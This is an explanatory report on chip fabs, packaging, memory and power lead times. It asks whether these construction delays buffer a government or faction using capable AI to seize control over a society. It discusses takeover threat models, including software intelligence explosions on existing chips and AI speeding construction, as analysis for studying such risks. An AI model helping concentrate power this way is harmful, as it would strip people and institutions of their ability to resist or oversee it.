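# How long chip fabs, power plants and grid connections take to build, and whether that limits how fast AI can be turned into control

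## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialized computer chips. Companies install these chips by the tens of thousands in large buildings called data centers, the biggest of which draw as much electricity as a city. Data centers depend on chip factories, power plants and usually a connection to the electric grid, and these take anywhere from months to more than a decade to build.

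Some people think those waits are a safeguard. A government, a company or a faction inside either one might obtain a very capable AI and try to turn it into control over a society, meaning the power to watch, direct and coerce people and institutions that would otherwise resist. The buffer claim is that this actor would still have to wait for concrete, turbines and chipmaking tools, which would give courts, legislatures and the public at least those years to respond. Whether the claim holds depends partly on construction schedules and partly on how much the actor could do with chips that are already running.

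### Who makes the claim and who doubts it

The buffer claim is most persuasive when we assume the most capable AI. Even a system that plans better than any general and persuades better than any campaigner needs chips for every copy and electricity for every hour of work. Monitoring a hundred million people, or replacing civil servants who refuse to cooperate, takes a great many copies at once. Control at that scale therefore grows with the number of powered chips, and intelligence alone does not build the power plants needed to run them.

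The construction would also be hard to hide. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, points out in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that a gigawatt-scale site employs thousands of construction workers from many organizations, and that satellite images show its cooling equipment. Epoch AI was writing about secrecy, but this also helps the buffer claim, since people can only use the years of construction if they notice it. They also need courts and legislatures that still function during those years.

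The best-known argument that AI's effects will be slow is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform economies and societies over decades, because developers have to turn new capabilities into products, people have to adopt them, and organizations have to change how they work, and each stage can only go so fast. Their main precedent is electrification, where productivity gains barely showed for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners had rebuilt their plants around the production line.

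These speed limits consist mostly of safety rules, habits and organizational inertia. Fabs (the factories that make chips) and power plants play almost no part in the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis. This matters a lot to anyone applying their conclusion elsewhere, because an actor with soldiers and police can impose some uses of AI without waiting for willing customers.

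Their later statements narrow the protection further. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they accept that an attacker can skip slow organizational adoption, and they write that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to the enriched uranium in a nuclear weapon. The bottleneck statement and the buffer claim can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because the first is about who can obtain a dangerous capability and the second is about how many copies someone can run. A rival who downloads a powerful model has the capability but still lacks the chips to run it for a whole country.

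In a September 2026 note, Narayanan still held that "The bottlenecks are external", as he and Kapoor had a year earlier in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. On this view, an AI does not remove limits outside itself by improving its own design. But he thought that if AI developed its own successors in a fully closed loop, people could lose the control that their part in the process now gives them.

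*Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (Epoch AI, 2025) contains the fuller argument for physical limits. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year between planning a project and using it. On that estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster of chips would arrive around 2035, rather than around 2030 as the earlier trend implied. Part of the delay is financial, though, because investors commit money in steps and wait to see what each step earns. A state that wanted control more than profit could skip that wait.

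The slowdown had not appeared a year later, either. Epoch AI's running list of findings, *AI scaling*, reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It is still early to judge a forecast about the next several years, but this growth is a reason to treat the forecast as tentative.

Most of the doubters accept that fabs are slow to build but object that an actor may not need new ones. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe AI that rapidly improves its own software on existing chips, which would concentrate power in whoever owns the chips and the algorithms. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note from the same institute, Forethought, finds a good chance that a fixed supply of chips would not slow this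 improvement.

Others expect the physical world itself to speed up. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), thinks that a vast population of superhuman AI agents could develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Williams's *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) lists radical transformation very soon after superintelligence among the views that many people in AI safety share. Epoch AI answers that almost nobody has worked out how hard any particular technology would be to build. The lack of such work also weakens confident claims that AI could never shorten the construction of a fab.

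### From wafer to powered data center

Turning silicon into working AI takes a chain of suppliers:

1. A fab prints circuits onto wafers, which are thin discs of silicon, and supplies bare processors. For the most advanced chips it needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography tools (EUV machines), which only the Dutch company ASML makes.
2. Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data.
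3. Advanced packaging joins processor and memory into one AI chip. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for the American designer Nvidia, calls its version CoWoS.
4. Server makers mount the chips on boards with ordinary processors and networking, and stack the boards in cabinets, or racks. This link supplies working computers.
5. The data center supplies the building, the cooling, the network between racks and the equipment that distributes electricity to them.
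6. Power plants supply the electricity, through the grid or from generators next door (on-site power). For a large customer the grid route requires interconnection: studies, an agreement and often new grid works.

The scarcest link in the chain limits how much AI can run. For example, a new power plant adds no computing capacity if there are no chips to use its electricity. If no link has spare capacity, an actor who wants to double the amount of running AI has to double the capacity of every link. But many of the links can be built at the same time, so the total wait is shorter than the sum of the separate waits.

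### Gigawatts and H100-equivalents

A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts and measures how fast electricity is used. Seattle uses around 9 million megawatt-hours a year, which Epoch AI converts to an average of about 1 GW. One Nvidia rack with 72 chips is a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, as much as 100 American homes and about ten times as much as a typical rack in a data center without AI. A gigawatt could therefore run at most 10,000 such racks, or 720,000 chips, even if none of the power went to cooling.

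An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. The unit is used to compare different chips, as horsepower is used to compare engines. Epoch AI puts an H100 at roughly a thousand trillion calculations per second. The AI circuitry in a 2024 iPad Pro performs 38 trillion, so one H100 is equivalent to about 26 iPads (a loose comparison, because the two figures count somewhat different operations). Training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 100,000 H100-equivalents and would have taken a single iPad some 400,000 years.

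Counting chips without converting them to H100-equivalents is misleading. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI counts as 2 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures only calculation speed, so two systems with the same rating can differ in memory or networking, and therefore in how many copies of a large model they can run.

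### Process, queue and legal time

Lead time is the time from the decision to build or buy something until it works at useful scale. In practice, both the start and the end are imprecise. Epoch AI acknowledges that it measures a fab's lead time from when investors can credibly signal that they will pay to somewhere between the first chips and full production. Other published figures start at groundbreaking and leave out permits and planning, so two accurate figures for the same plant can differ by years.

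A lead time consists of queue time, legal time and process time. Suppose a developer orders a gas turbine for a new data center. The turbine burns natural gas in compressed air, and the hot gas spins rows of metal blades that drive a generator. Queue time is the wait while the manufacturer serves earlier customers. Legal time covers the regulator's emissions review and any lawsuits from neighbors. Process time is the time it takes to cast the blades and to assemble, transport, install and test the machine.

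A favored buyer can take another customer's place in the queue for gas turbines, but the factory makes no more turbines than before. A government can waive the emissions review, and a company may go ahead without waiting for it. According to Epoch AI, xAI may have deployed turbines before it had permits for them. Neither the buyer nor the government can speed up the casting of turbine blades, because the molten alloy has to solidify slowly enough to avoid defects.

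The parts also overlap, so shortening some of them saves no time on its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an order spends 24 months in the queue, 12 months in manufacturing, and 6 months in installation and testing. The legal review takes 18 months, starts on the day of the order, and must end before installation begins. Installation can't begin until month 36 anyway, so shortening only the review would not finish the project sooner.

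| What the buyer can do | Months until the turbine runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing special | 42 |
| Get the review waived | 42 |
| Jump the queue | 24 |
| Do both | 18 |

The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, and it sets the total time. Waiving the review alone saves no time here, because the review would have finished while the buyer was still in the queue. A waiver helps only if the buyer also skips the queue, which puts the review on the critical path.

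With both shortcuts, 18 months remain, all of it process time. Those months would be a hard floor if no amount of money, priority or legal authority could shorten them. Usually some of that time can be cut, since builders can pay for night shifts and larger crews. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, where one to two years is typical. So the process time that builders report from ordinary commercial projects is an upper bound on the hard floor, which may be much lower.

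### Stock and pipeline

An actor who seizes power starts with a stock and a pipeline. The stock is everything already operating, including chips, power plants and data centers. The pipeline is the capacity that somebody has already ordered or begun to build, which will arrive without any new decision. Most of what starts operating in the next two or three years is already in the pipeline.

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that AI data centers in the United States used around 5 GW and expected them to use 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. Whoever controlled those sites at the end of 2027 would have four to six times the earlier capacity without having ordered any of it. Lead times therefore limit only the growth beyond the pipeline. If a complete new build takes five years, one ordered today adds nothing until then, but running capacity may multiply in the meantime as projects in the pipeline are finished.

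A pipeline can shrink. The developer Crusoe cut its Goodnight data center in Texas from seven planned buildings to perhaps three or four. Deliveries also depend on suppliers, and foreign chipmakers might stop supplying a government that had just seized power.

The stock also matters because its present owners use it for many things. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Someone who could commandeer all the rest would have between 2.3 and 4 times as much as those three companies, without building anything. No single government could reach all of it, since the chips sit in many countries, but the figure gives an idea of how much computing power someone could gain by reallocating existing chips.

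### Three tests

The buffer claim has to pass three tests:

1. How long does a new build take, from decision to useful scale, when a determined actor has jumped the queues and waived the reviews?
2. How much control needs a new build at all, given the stock and the pipeline?
3. Can AI shorten the physical work?

If even one of these conditions fails, construction times may not limit how fast AI can be turned into control. A fab that takes many years to build doesn't protect people from a regime that can run its surveillance on existing chips. And if AI and robots could do the construction in a fraction of the time, today's construction times would be a poor guide to the minimum in the future.

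"Control" is too vague to measure in chips. The number an actor needs depends on the use, and reading a city's messages is a very different job from replacing a country's workforce. To estimate how AI would affect construction, Epoch AI recommends a procedure that it would apply to any future technology: define the thing to build, state what the AI can do and which machines it commands, then estimate the time. Epoch AI's own example is a self-replicating interstellar probe, which is much harder to specify than a gas turbine.

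## Building a new chip fab

A leading-edge fab costs more than $20 billion, and most of the money buys machines. Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, an engineering company that has worked on nearly 300 fabs, said in a talk reported by Semiconductor Digest that the building costs only $4 billion to $6 billion. Construction is also only the first part of the schedule. After that, the owner has to install the machines and learn to make working chips.

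### From bare land to connected tools

The builder first needs a site. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists the requirements. A fab can occupy hundreds of acres, and it needs ground that hardly vibrates, some distance from highways, airports and railways. It uses around five million gallons of water a day, and as much electricity in a year as 50,000 homes. Suppliers of rare gases and specialty chemicals also need land nearby. Singapore shortens this step by preparing industrial estates with power and roads before a chipmaker asks for one.

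Permits and design come next, and can overlap with construction. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives Exyte's figures by region. In the United States, permits and design take 14 to 20 months, and construction starts in month 14. In Taiwan, they take 6 to 13 months, and construction starts in month 6. Engineers may still be designing the interior while crews pour the foundations.

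Building the shell looks like ordinary construction, though on a very large scale. Crews lay pipes and utility trenches, then build a lower level called the subfab, which holds the pumps and pipework that serve the tools above. The slab over the subfab has holes so that air can flow down and out of the production floor. The large fab Blaschitz uses as an example needs 785,000 cubic yards of concrete, 83,000 tons of steel reinforcement, 5,600 miles of cable and 30 to 40 million hours of work.

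The production floor is a cleanroom. Fans constantly push filtered air through it because a single particle can ruin a chip. In Exyte's example it covers 40,000 square meters, more than five soccer fields. Most tools can't come in until the room is clean, but a builder can save time by finishing one part of the floor first and moving tools into it while crews complete the rest.

Exyte's example fab has 2,000 tools, each with about 50 connections for utilities such as power, water, gases and exhaust. That makes about 100,000 connections (Semiconductor Digest gives the total as "over 50,000", which is lower than its own figures imply). A single EUV lithography tool ships in 40 freight containers, on 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

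A chipmaker has to order tools long before the cleanroom is ready. A county commissioner near Intel's site in Ohio told the public radio station WVXU that the wait is about two years (*Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab*, 2026). A local politician is not the best authority on chip tools, but chipmakers also act as if the wait is long. TSMC told investors in July 2026 that it works with its tool suppliers well in advance and therefore expected no bottleneck in its expansion (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

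The wait for tools can overlap with construction, so it often adds no time. But if the wait really is two years, it would delay a fab in Taiwan, where construction takes only 13 months, unless the company ordered the tools before breaking ground. A favored buyer could also get its tools sooner, but another fab would then wait longer.

### From test wafers to volume output

Once the tools are running, engineers send test wafers through the line. A wafer takes many weeks to pass through all the steps, so engineers can wait that long to find out whether a change worked. They then qualify the line by showing that its chips meet their specifications and keep working over time. Some customers accept chips before qualification is complete, and the industry calls this early output risk production.

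The fab's useful output depends on its yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. In the simplest textbook model, defects land on the wafer at random and the yield is e^(−A×D), where A is the chip's area in square centimeters and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimeter.

A large AI processor has an area of about 8 square centimeters. If a new production line has 0.3 fatal defects per square centimeter, only 9 percent of these chips work. If engineers reduce the rate to 0.1, 45 percent work, so the same tools and wafers produce five times as many working chips. Both defect rates are invented for illustration. For a chip of 1 square centimeter, the same improvement raises the yield only from 74 to 90 percent. An immature line therefore lowers the yield of large AI chips much more than that of small chips, although designers recover some of the loss by switching off the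 faulty parts of a chip and selling it with the rest working.

Companies usually announce "volume production" well before a line brings in much revenue. Chipmakers label each generation of their manufacturing process 4nm, 3nm, 2nm and so on, with lower numbers for newer generations. TSMC began high-volume manufacturing of its 2nm generation in the fourth quarter of 2025, with what it called good yield, according to its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, 2nm brought in 3 percent of the company's wafer revenue, compared with 30 percent for 3nm.

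Much of the work on yield can happen before the new fab exists. TSMC's next generation, A14, should enter risk production in 2027 and volume production in 2028. By July 2026 the company had reported that close to 90 percent of its A14 test memories worked. A company with a mature process in one fab can copy it to the next, where it mostly has to match results it has already achieved.

### What the averages measure

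The broadest data on construction times come from VerWey, who used an industry database called World Fab Forecast. For 635 greenfield fabs (fabs on new sites) built around the world between 1990 and 2020, he found that the mean time from the start of construction to the start of production was 682 days, or a little over 22 months.

| Region | VerWey: construction start to production | Exyte: construction only | Exyte: permits, design and construction |
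|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 days (19 months) | – | – |
| South Korea | 620 days (20 months) | – | – |
| Taiwan | 654 days (21 months) | 13 months | 19 months |
| Europe (VerWey adds the Middle East) | 690 days (23 months) | 24 months | 34 months |
| China | 701 days (23 months) | – | – |
| Americas (Exyte: US only) | 736 days (24 months) | 24 months | 38 months |
| Southeast Asia (Exyte: Singapore and Malaysia) | 781 days (26 months) | 16 months | 23 months |

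The average time to build a fab in the United States rose 38 percent, from 665 days in the first decade of the data to 918 days in the last, while the number of new projects fell from 55 to 22. In China, the average fell from 747 days to 675 between the last two decades, and the number of projects rose from 75 to 95.

VerWey attributes part of the American slowness to permits. Permits plausibly slow the whole project, but they are a weak explanation for these numbers, because he counts from the start of construction and builders must get many of their permits before then. Lost practice would fit the American and Chinese trends better. It fits Taiwan less well, since the average there rose from 610 to 703 days and then fell to 642 while the number of projects barely changed. Fabs also became larger and more complicated, and the averages don't correct for that.

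The study has other limits. It leaves out expansions of existing plants, which TSMC and Samsung often choose over new sites. It also mixes fabs that make decades-old kinds of chip with the most advanced ones. The ranking of regions changes when VerWey looks only at very large fabs, those that can start at least 100,000 wafers a month. Among these, China was the fastest at 655 days and Taiwan the slowest at 731. Foreign companies owned most of China's big advanced fabs, so China's figure partly reflects Korean and Taiwanese skill. The study includes only fabs that had reached production by December 2020, so its averages are somewhat too optimistic because they omit projects that stalled or were abandoned half-built.

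Exyte's figures seem to show a wider gap, with 38 months in the United States and 19 in Taiwan. Blaschitz's talk gave about 20 months for one very large Taiwanese fab, whose American owner he declined to name. Exyte's totals include permits and design, so they should be longer than VerWey's, but the Taiwanese figure is shorter.

Exyte's figure is probably shorter because it ends at handover, while VerWey's runs until production. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* describes the 19 months as running "from permitting and design to handover", and a contractor hands over a building before the owner has finished getting the manufacturing process running. A recent fab in Singapore gives an idea of the difference. VSMC, a joint venture of the chipmakers Vanguard and NXP, needed 22 months of construction there before it could process its first sample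 lot, according to Evertiq's *VSMC opens its first 12-inch fab in Tampines, Singapore* (2026). Exyte allows 16 months for construction in that region.

The two sources also cover different sets of projects. VerWey averages three decades of projects by all kinds of builders, while Exyte, a specialist contractor, describes what it now considers normal, in material that also promotes its planning software. Neither gives a full lead time, because a fab that has just produced its first wafers is still some way from producing at a useful scale.

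Exyte's figures better show how much time a determined builder could save. A fab takes 19 months longer to build in the United States than in Taiwan, with 8 of those months added before construction starts and 11 during it. A government that waived every American permit could save at most the 14 months before construction, and in practice less, because somebody still has to design the fab. The 11-month difference during construction arises partly because Taiwanese crews work around the clock and partly because they have more experience. Blaschitz says that a Taiwanese construction drawing leaves out half of what a Western one contains, because the crews build fabs every day and don't need the detail.

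### Recent projects

| Fab | Earliest milestone | Volume output | What set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | Announced in 2020 | Late 2024 | First fab on a new site, with slow American construction |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | Building complete by April 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) | Tool installation, sped up by strong demand |
| TSMC Kumamoto, second fab | Under construction by October 2025 | December 2028 (planned start) | A change of product, and subsidy talks |
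| Intel Ohio, first fab | Announced in January 2022 | 2030 or 2031 (planned start) | Too few committed customers |
| Lingang, Shanghai | Construction began in June 2026 | Around May 2028 at China's average pace | Too early to tell |

TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020. The first fab entered high-volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to the text of an earnings call on SemiWiki, between four and five years after the announcement. It made 4nm chips, using a process TSMC had already developed. Blaschitz attributes slow American projects to a less experienced workforce and complicated regulation, which probably account for much of the delay in Arizona.

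The second Arizona fab shows how the later steps can go faster. TSMC told investors in April 2026 that construction was complete. In July, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) still put the arrival of the tools in the fourth quarter, about half a year after TSMC's announcement. Since the building was already finished, the gap could be due to fitting out the cleanroom or waiting for tools.

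UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期* reports that by October 15 TSMC was moving tools into its second Arizona fab and expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of its earlier schedule. That would be 9 to 12 months from moving tools in to volume production. Customers want the capacity badly, and by then TSMC will have been running the 3nm process in Taiwan for almost five years.

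Intel is allowing much longer for the same stage at Fab 62, also in Arizona. It began installing tools there in October 2026 and expects the fab to operate before the end of 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*. Intel has not said which process the fab will run, and a company still deciding what to make has less reason to hurry. TSMC's 9 to 12 months is therefore the better guide to how long the physical work takes.

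TSMC changed its plans for its second fab in Kumamoto, Japan, after construction had begun. TrendForce (2025) reported that construction was under way by October 2025 but that TSMC had not yet fixed a date for output. The company had planned to make chips of 6nm and older generations there, but in February 2026 it switched to 3nm because it expected more demand from AI.

The Japanese government approved the new plan on October 16, 2026. Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026) gives December 2028 as the start of production, at 6,000 wafers a month, down from 48,000 in the old plan. The chips will be much more advanced, but the fab will be small. Its final capacity depends on how much Japan pays. According to JawaPos' *TSMC Bakal Produksi Cip 3 Nanometer di Kumamoto*, the subsidy for this stage is 645.1 billion yen, 38 percent of the 1.70 trillion yen investment.

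If production starts on that date, Kumamoto will have taken at least 38 months from the start of construction, twice the Japanese average in VerWey's data. That schedule depends on more than the physical work, because TSMC says it will proceed in phases as the market demands and on the premise of government support, according to The Tribune's *TSMC plans 3nm semiconductor manufacturing at second Japan factory*. A government that wanted the chips urgently could offer both the money and a guaranteed buyer on the first day.

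Intel's project in Ohio is the most extreme example. Intel announced it in January 2022 and broke ground eight months later, with production due in 2025 (Fortune, *Intel was set to open a multibillion-dollar Ohio semiconductor plant in 2025*, 2025). By January 2025, crews had worked 6.4 million hours and poured more than 200,000 cubic yards of concrete (Intel, *Press Kit*). By Exyte's figures, that is about a fifth of the labor needed for a single large fab, and Intel was building two. Chandrasekaran, Intel's head of manufacturing, told employees in a February 2025 letter that the basement level had been finished only in the previous quarter (*Ohio One Construction Timeline Update*, 2025).

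In October 2026 Intel installed the first major roof-scale steel truss. It now expects to complete the first fab in 2030 and start production in 2030 or 2031, according to Asianet Newsable's *Intel's $28B Ohio Chip Project Hits Construction Milestone After Years Of Delays*. Production would then start eight or nine years after the announcement.

Almost none of the delay in Ohio came from physical limits. Intel's manufacturing business was losing money and sold mostly to Intel itself, so the company slowed construction until outside customers signed up. An analyst told WVXU that Intel's previous chief executive had been much more willing to build without such commitments. The Ohio project therefore doesn't show that a fab needs nine years to build.

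China is harder to assess because the public record is thinner. Hua Hong, a Chinese company that makes older kinds of chip, was still increasing output at its Wuxi line in June 2026, although its 40nm process was already in stable mass production (Li 2026, *China specialty foundry Hua Hong Grace rides 40nm low-power process*). A larger test of China's building speed began on June 29, 2026, when work started on a fab in Shanghai's Lingang area whose first phase covers about 620,000 square meters (Yicai, *上海临港新片区芯港集成晶圆制造项目正式开工*). At China's recent average of 675 days, it would start production in early May 2028. Neither project is strong evidence of how fast China could build fabs for advanced AI chips, which would also need the most advanced tools.

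### An experienced builder and a newcomer

TSMC is probably the fastest builder when it works in Taiwan. In October 2026 it announced another 3nm fab in Tainan, with production due to start in the first half of 2028, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026). That would be only 15 to 20 months from announcement to production.

This number calls for caution because it is a plan, and because Tainan already has TSMC fabs, with trained staff and suppliers close by. TSMC may also have started work before announcing the fab. It almost certainly did so with a different Tainan fab, which it told investors in April 2026 was due for volume production in the first half of 2027. That is only 9 to 14 months later, and Exyte needs 19 months just to reach handover.

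The averages give a somewhat longer time of 27 months. Exyte allows six months in Taiwan before construction begins, and the Taiwanese fabs of the last decade in VerWey's data took an average of another 21 months to start production. An experienced builder on prepared land therefore seems to need at least about two years from decision to first volume output, and probably another year to reach full output.

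TSMC allows much more time for a new American site. It has applied for tax breaks on a possible fab in Brazos County, Texas, where construction would start in 2027, commercial operation in 2031 and full operation in 2032. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* notes that TSMC has budgeted for most of the tools in 2030 and that the filing doesn't commit it to build anything.

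That schedule doesn't seem rushed, and an emergency program might cut the usual four or five years considerably. If American crews could match Taiwan's 19 months to handover, and the tools then took the 9 to 12 months TSMC plans at its second Arizona fab, volume output would begin after 28 to 31 months. Nobody has built a leading-edge fab in the United States that quickly, and doing so would require far more experienced workers than the country now has.

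A newcomer has to develop the process as well as build the fab. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman, said in July 2026 that developing a process generation such as A14, building the capacity and increasing output now takes five to seven years. Wei has an obvious interest in discouraging customers from waiting for a rival, but his estimate is for TSMC, which starts each generation with what it learned from the previous one. A newcomer could save time by settling for an older process, but its chips would then do less work for the same electricity. Five years therefore seems optimistic for a newcomer that wants leading-edge chips without outside help.

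The newcomer can buy much of the equipment that TSMC uses, but it's much harder to buy the settings for each tool, or the judgment to recognize which of many small adjustments is ruining the chips. Engineers develop that judgment by running wafers and studying the failures, and each attempt takes weeks. A rich company can run many attempts at once, but it can't make a wafer finish much sooner, and it often has to see the result of one attempt before deciding what to try next. Even TSMC reserves land in Taiwan for its newest process, because the engineers who run it have to work closely with the ones who developed it.

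A newcomer could instead borrow an experienced company's knowledge. The newcomer an analyst mentioned on TSMC's July call is Elon Musk's planned Terafab, also in Texas. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reports that by October TSMC was considering working with Terafab, but that Wei said TSMC should run any such fab so that it controlled production. Musk had offered at most to sublease part of the site. TSMC also has nearly 20 fab projects under way, so experienced people are scarce even at TSMC.

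A government that seized TSMC's Arizona site would have finished buildings, working tools and whichever local staff agreed to stay. But it would probably still need the cooperation of engineers in Taiwan to introduce a newer process or fix a yield problem that the remaining staff had never seen.

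## Getting more AI chips from existing fabs

An actor who can't wait for a new fab can try to get more AI chips from existing ones. This could mean diverting advanced wafers from phones and PCs, adding tools to existing cleanrooms, or expanding advanced packaging and the production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Some of these steps take only months. But an AI chip needs a processor, memory and packaging, so extra processors are of little use if memory or packaging runs short.

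### Redirecting wafers

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips from the four largest designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12 percent of the world's 3nm to 5nm wafers in 2025. Smartphones and other products used most of the rest. But the same four companies used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and more than 90 percent of its HBM by value.

Nobody publishes these shares, so Epoch AI calculated them. It estimated how many chips each designer sold, mostly from revenue and average prices, and added those that Nvidia and AMD had finished or started making but not yet sold. It then calculated how many wafers the chips needed, based on the size of each processor and the fraction of processors that work. It did similar calculations for memory and packaging.

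Epoch AI estimated the world's supply of wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from these lines by an estimated price per wafer, then scaling up because TSMC makes about 90 percent of the total. The HBM figure comes from market estimates by the memory maker Micron. The packaging figure comes from analysts because TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity.

Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI ran the calculation 10,000 times with different plausible values. In about 5 percent of the runs for 2025, the four designers used more HBM than the world produced. This impossible result shows how rough the inputs are, but errors of this size can't explain the difference between 12 percent and 90 percent.

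| Component | Supply for chips made in 2025 | Share the four designers used | Chips they could have made with all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | About 12% | About 8 times as many |
| CoWoS packaging | 580,000–625,000 wafers | Over 90% | At most 1.1 times as many |
| HBM | About $31.6 billion | Over 90% | At most 1.1 times as many |

The last column follows from the shares. If these companies had received every advanced wafer in 2025, they could have made about eight times as many processors, but with enough packaging and HBM for at most 11 percent more chips, they would have had to store the rest of the processors.

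Epoch AI assumes that a fab makes a processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, so redirected wafers would take at least that long to become AI chips.

A fab also can't switch a line to any design it likes, because each chip is designed for one process, and moving it to another means redesigning much of it. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips use TSMC's 5nm family of processes, while its newer Rubin chips use 3nm. Someone who took over a 5nm line could therefore make Blackwell chips fairly soon, but not Rubin chips.

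### The shortage in 2026

By 2026 the wafers themselves had become scarce. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips*, a May 2026 paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that chips have replaced electric power as the tightest constraint on AI companies.

Part of its evidence is statements by executives. Wei of TSMC said in January that his customers were short of wafers rather than power. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in February that chips were "again" the bottleneck, and in March OpenAI's chief operating officer named memory in particular. These executives aren't neutral, since AI companies want their suppliers to build more and TSMC benefits when customers believe its wafers are valuable.

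The rental price of an H100 is good evidence that computing power is scarce. Computing power normally gets cheaper as better chips arrive, but CNAS reports that renting an H100 cost more in 2026 than several years earlier. The price is weaker evidence about the cause, because the rent also covers a building and electricity, and a shortage of either would raise it too.

TSMC's heavy use of its production lines is better evidence that chips are the problem. According to CNAS, TSMC used about 70 percent of its 3nm capacity in early 2025. By late 2025 it was using around 100 percent, and sometimes more, by postponing maintenance. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. Customers have booked its 2nm capacity through 2028 and all of a fourth Arizona fab that TSMC had not begun to build.

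CNAS has a reason to emphasize the shortage, because the shortage supports its argument for keeping American chips out of China. But it also reports contrary evidence, such as Microsoft naming energy as its main concern in late 2025. The tightest constraint depends on what each company has already bought.

Epoch AI's 12 percent figure is compatible with the shortage CNAS describes, because Epoch AI counts all lines from 3nm to 5nm over the whole of 2025, whereas the newest AI chips from Nvidia and Google all need 3nm lines. A government could still divert 3nm wafers from phones to AI chips, but the spare capacity of early 2025 is gone.

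Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) makes a similar point about the whole AI boom. Before ChatGPT, the industry made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and fabs could easily move that capacity to AI. This let AI chip production grow much faster at first than building new fabs would have allowed, but capacity that has already moved to AI can't be moved again.

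So far AI companies have obtained wafers mostly by outbidding other customers. This has limits because TSMC reserves capacity for reliable customers such as Apple even when others would pay more, and long contracts tie up much of the rest. A government with authority over the fabs could cancel those contracts. Taiwan's government has that authority for most advanced wafers, so someone who seized power in Washington or Beijing would not gain it.

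CNAS attributes the shortage to suppliers' caution. TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, because they had lost money by overbuilding after the pandemic. A government could overcome this caution by promising to buy the output, but new fabs would still take years to build.

### Expanding packaging

Packaging has been the easiest part of the supply chain to expand. In a CoWoS package, the processor and the HBM sit side by side on a thin piece of silicon, with thousands of wires connecting them. These wires are much coarser than the circuits in the processor, so a packaging line doesn't need EUV machines.

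According to Epoch AI's figures, TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. That is a four- to sixfold increase in two years, about the time a new fab takes to start producing.

CNAS cites a description of packaging in 2026 as "tight but easing". Even so, a packaging shortage reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million. But a determined actor could probably double packaging capacity in about a year, since TSMC nearly did so in 2025 while operating as an ordinary business.

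### Expanding memory

HBM is made of DRAM, the same kind of memory that phones and PCs use. To make it, a memory maker etches vertical holes through each memory die (a single piece of silicon), fills them with copper, grinds the wafer down to a few hundredths of a millimeter and stacks the dies. A company with the equipment for these extra steps can therefore convert ordinary DRAM production to HBM. In its model of Huawei's production, Epoch AI allows five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing an AI chip.

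Making HBM instead of standard DRAM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte, according to CNAS. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, so it uses wafer space that could have made 240 to 320 gigabytes of standard DRAM, enough for 30 to 40 phones with 8 gigabytes each.

AI already accounts for most of the demand for DRAM, so giving it all the memory that other products use would less than double AI's supply. Competition for DRAM made some kinds more than 600 percent more expensive in 2025. Analysts expected the shortage to shrink the PC market by 11 percent and the smartphone market by 13 percent in 2026.

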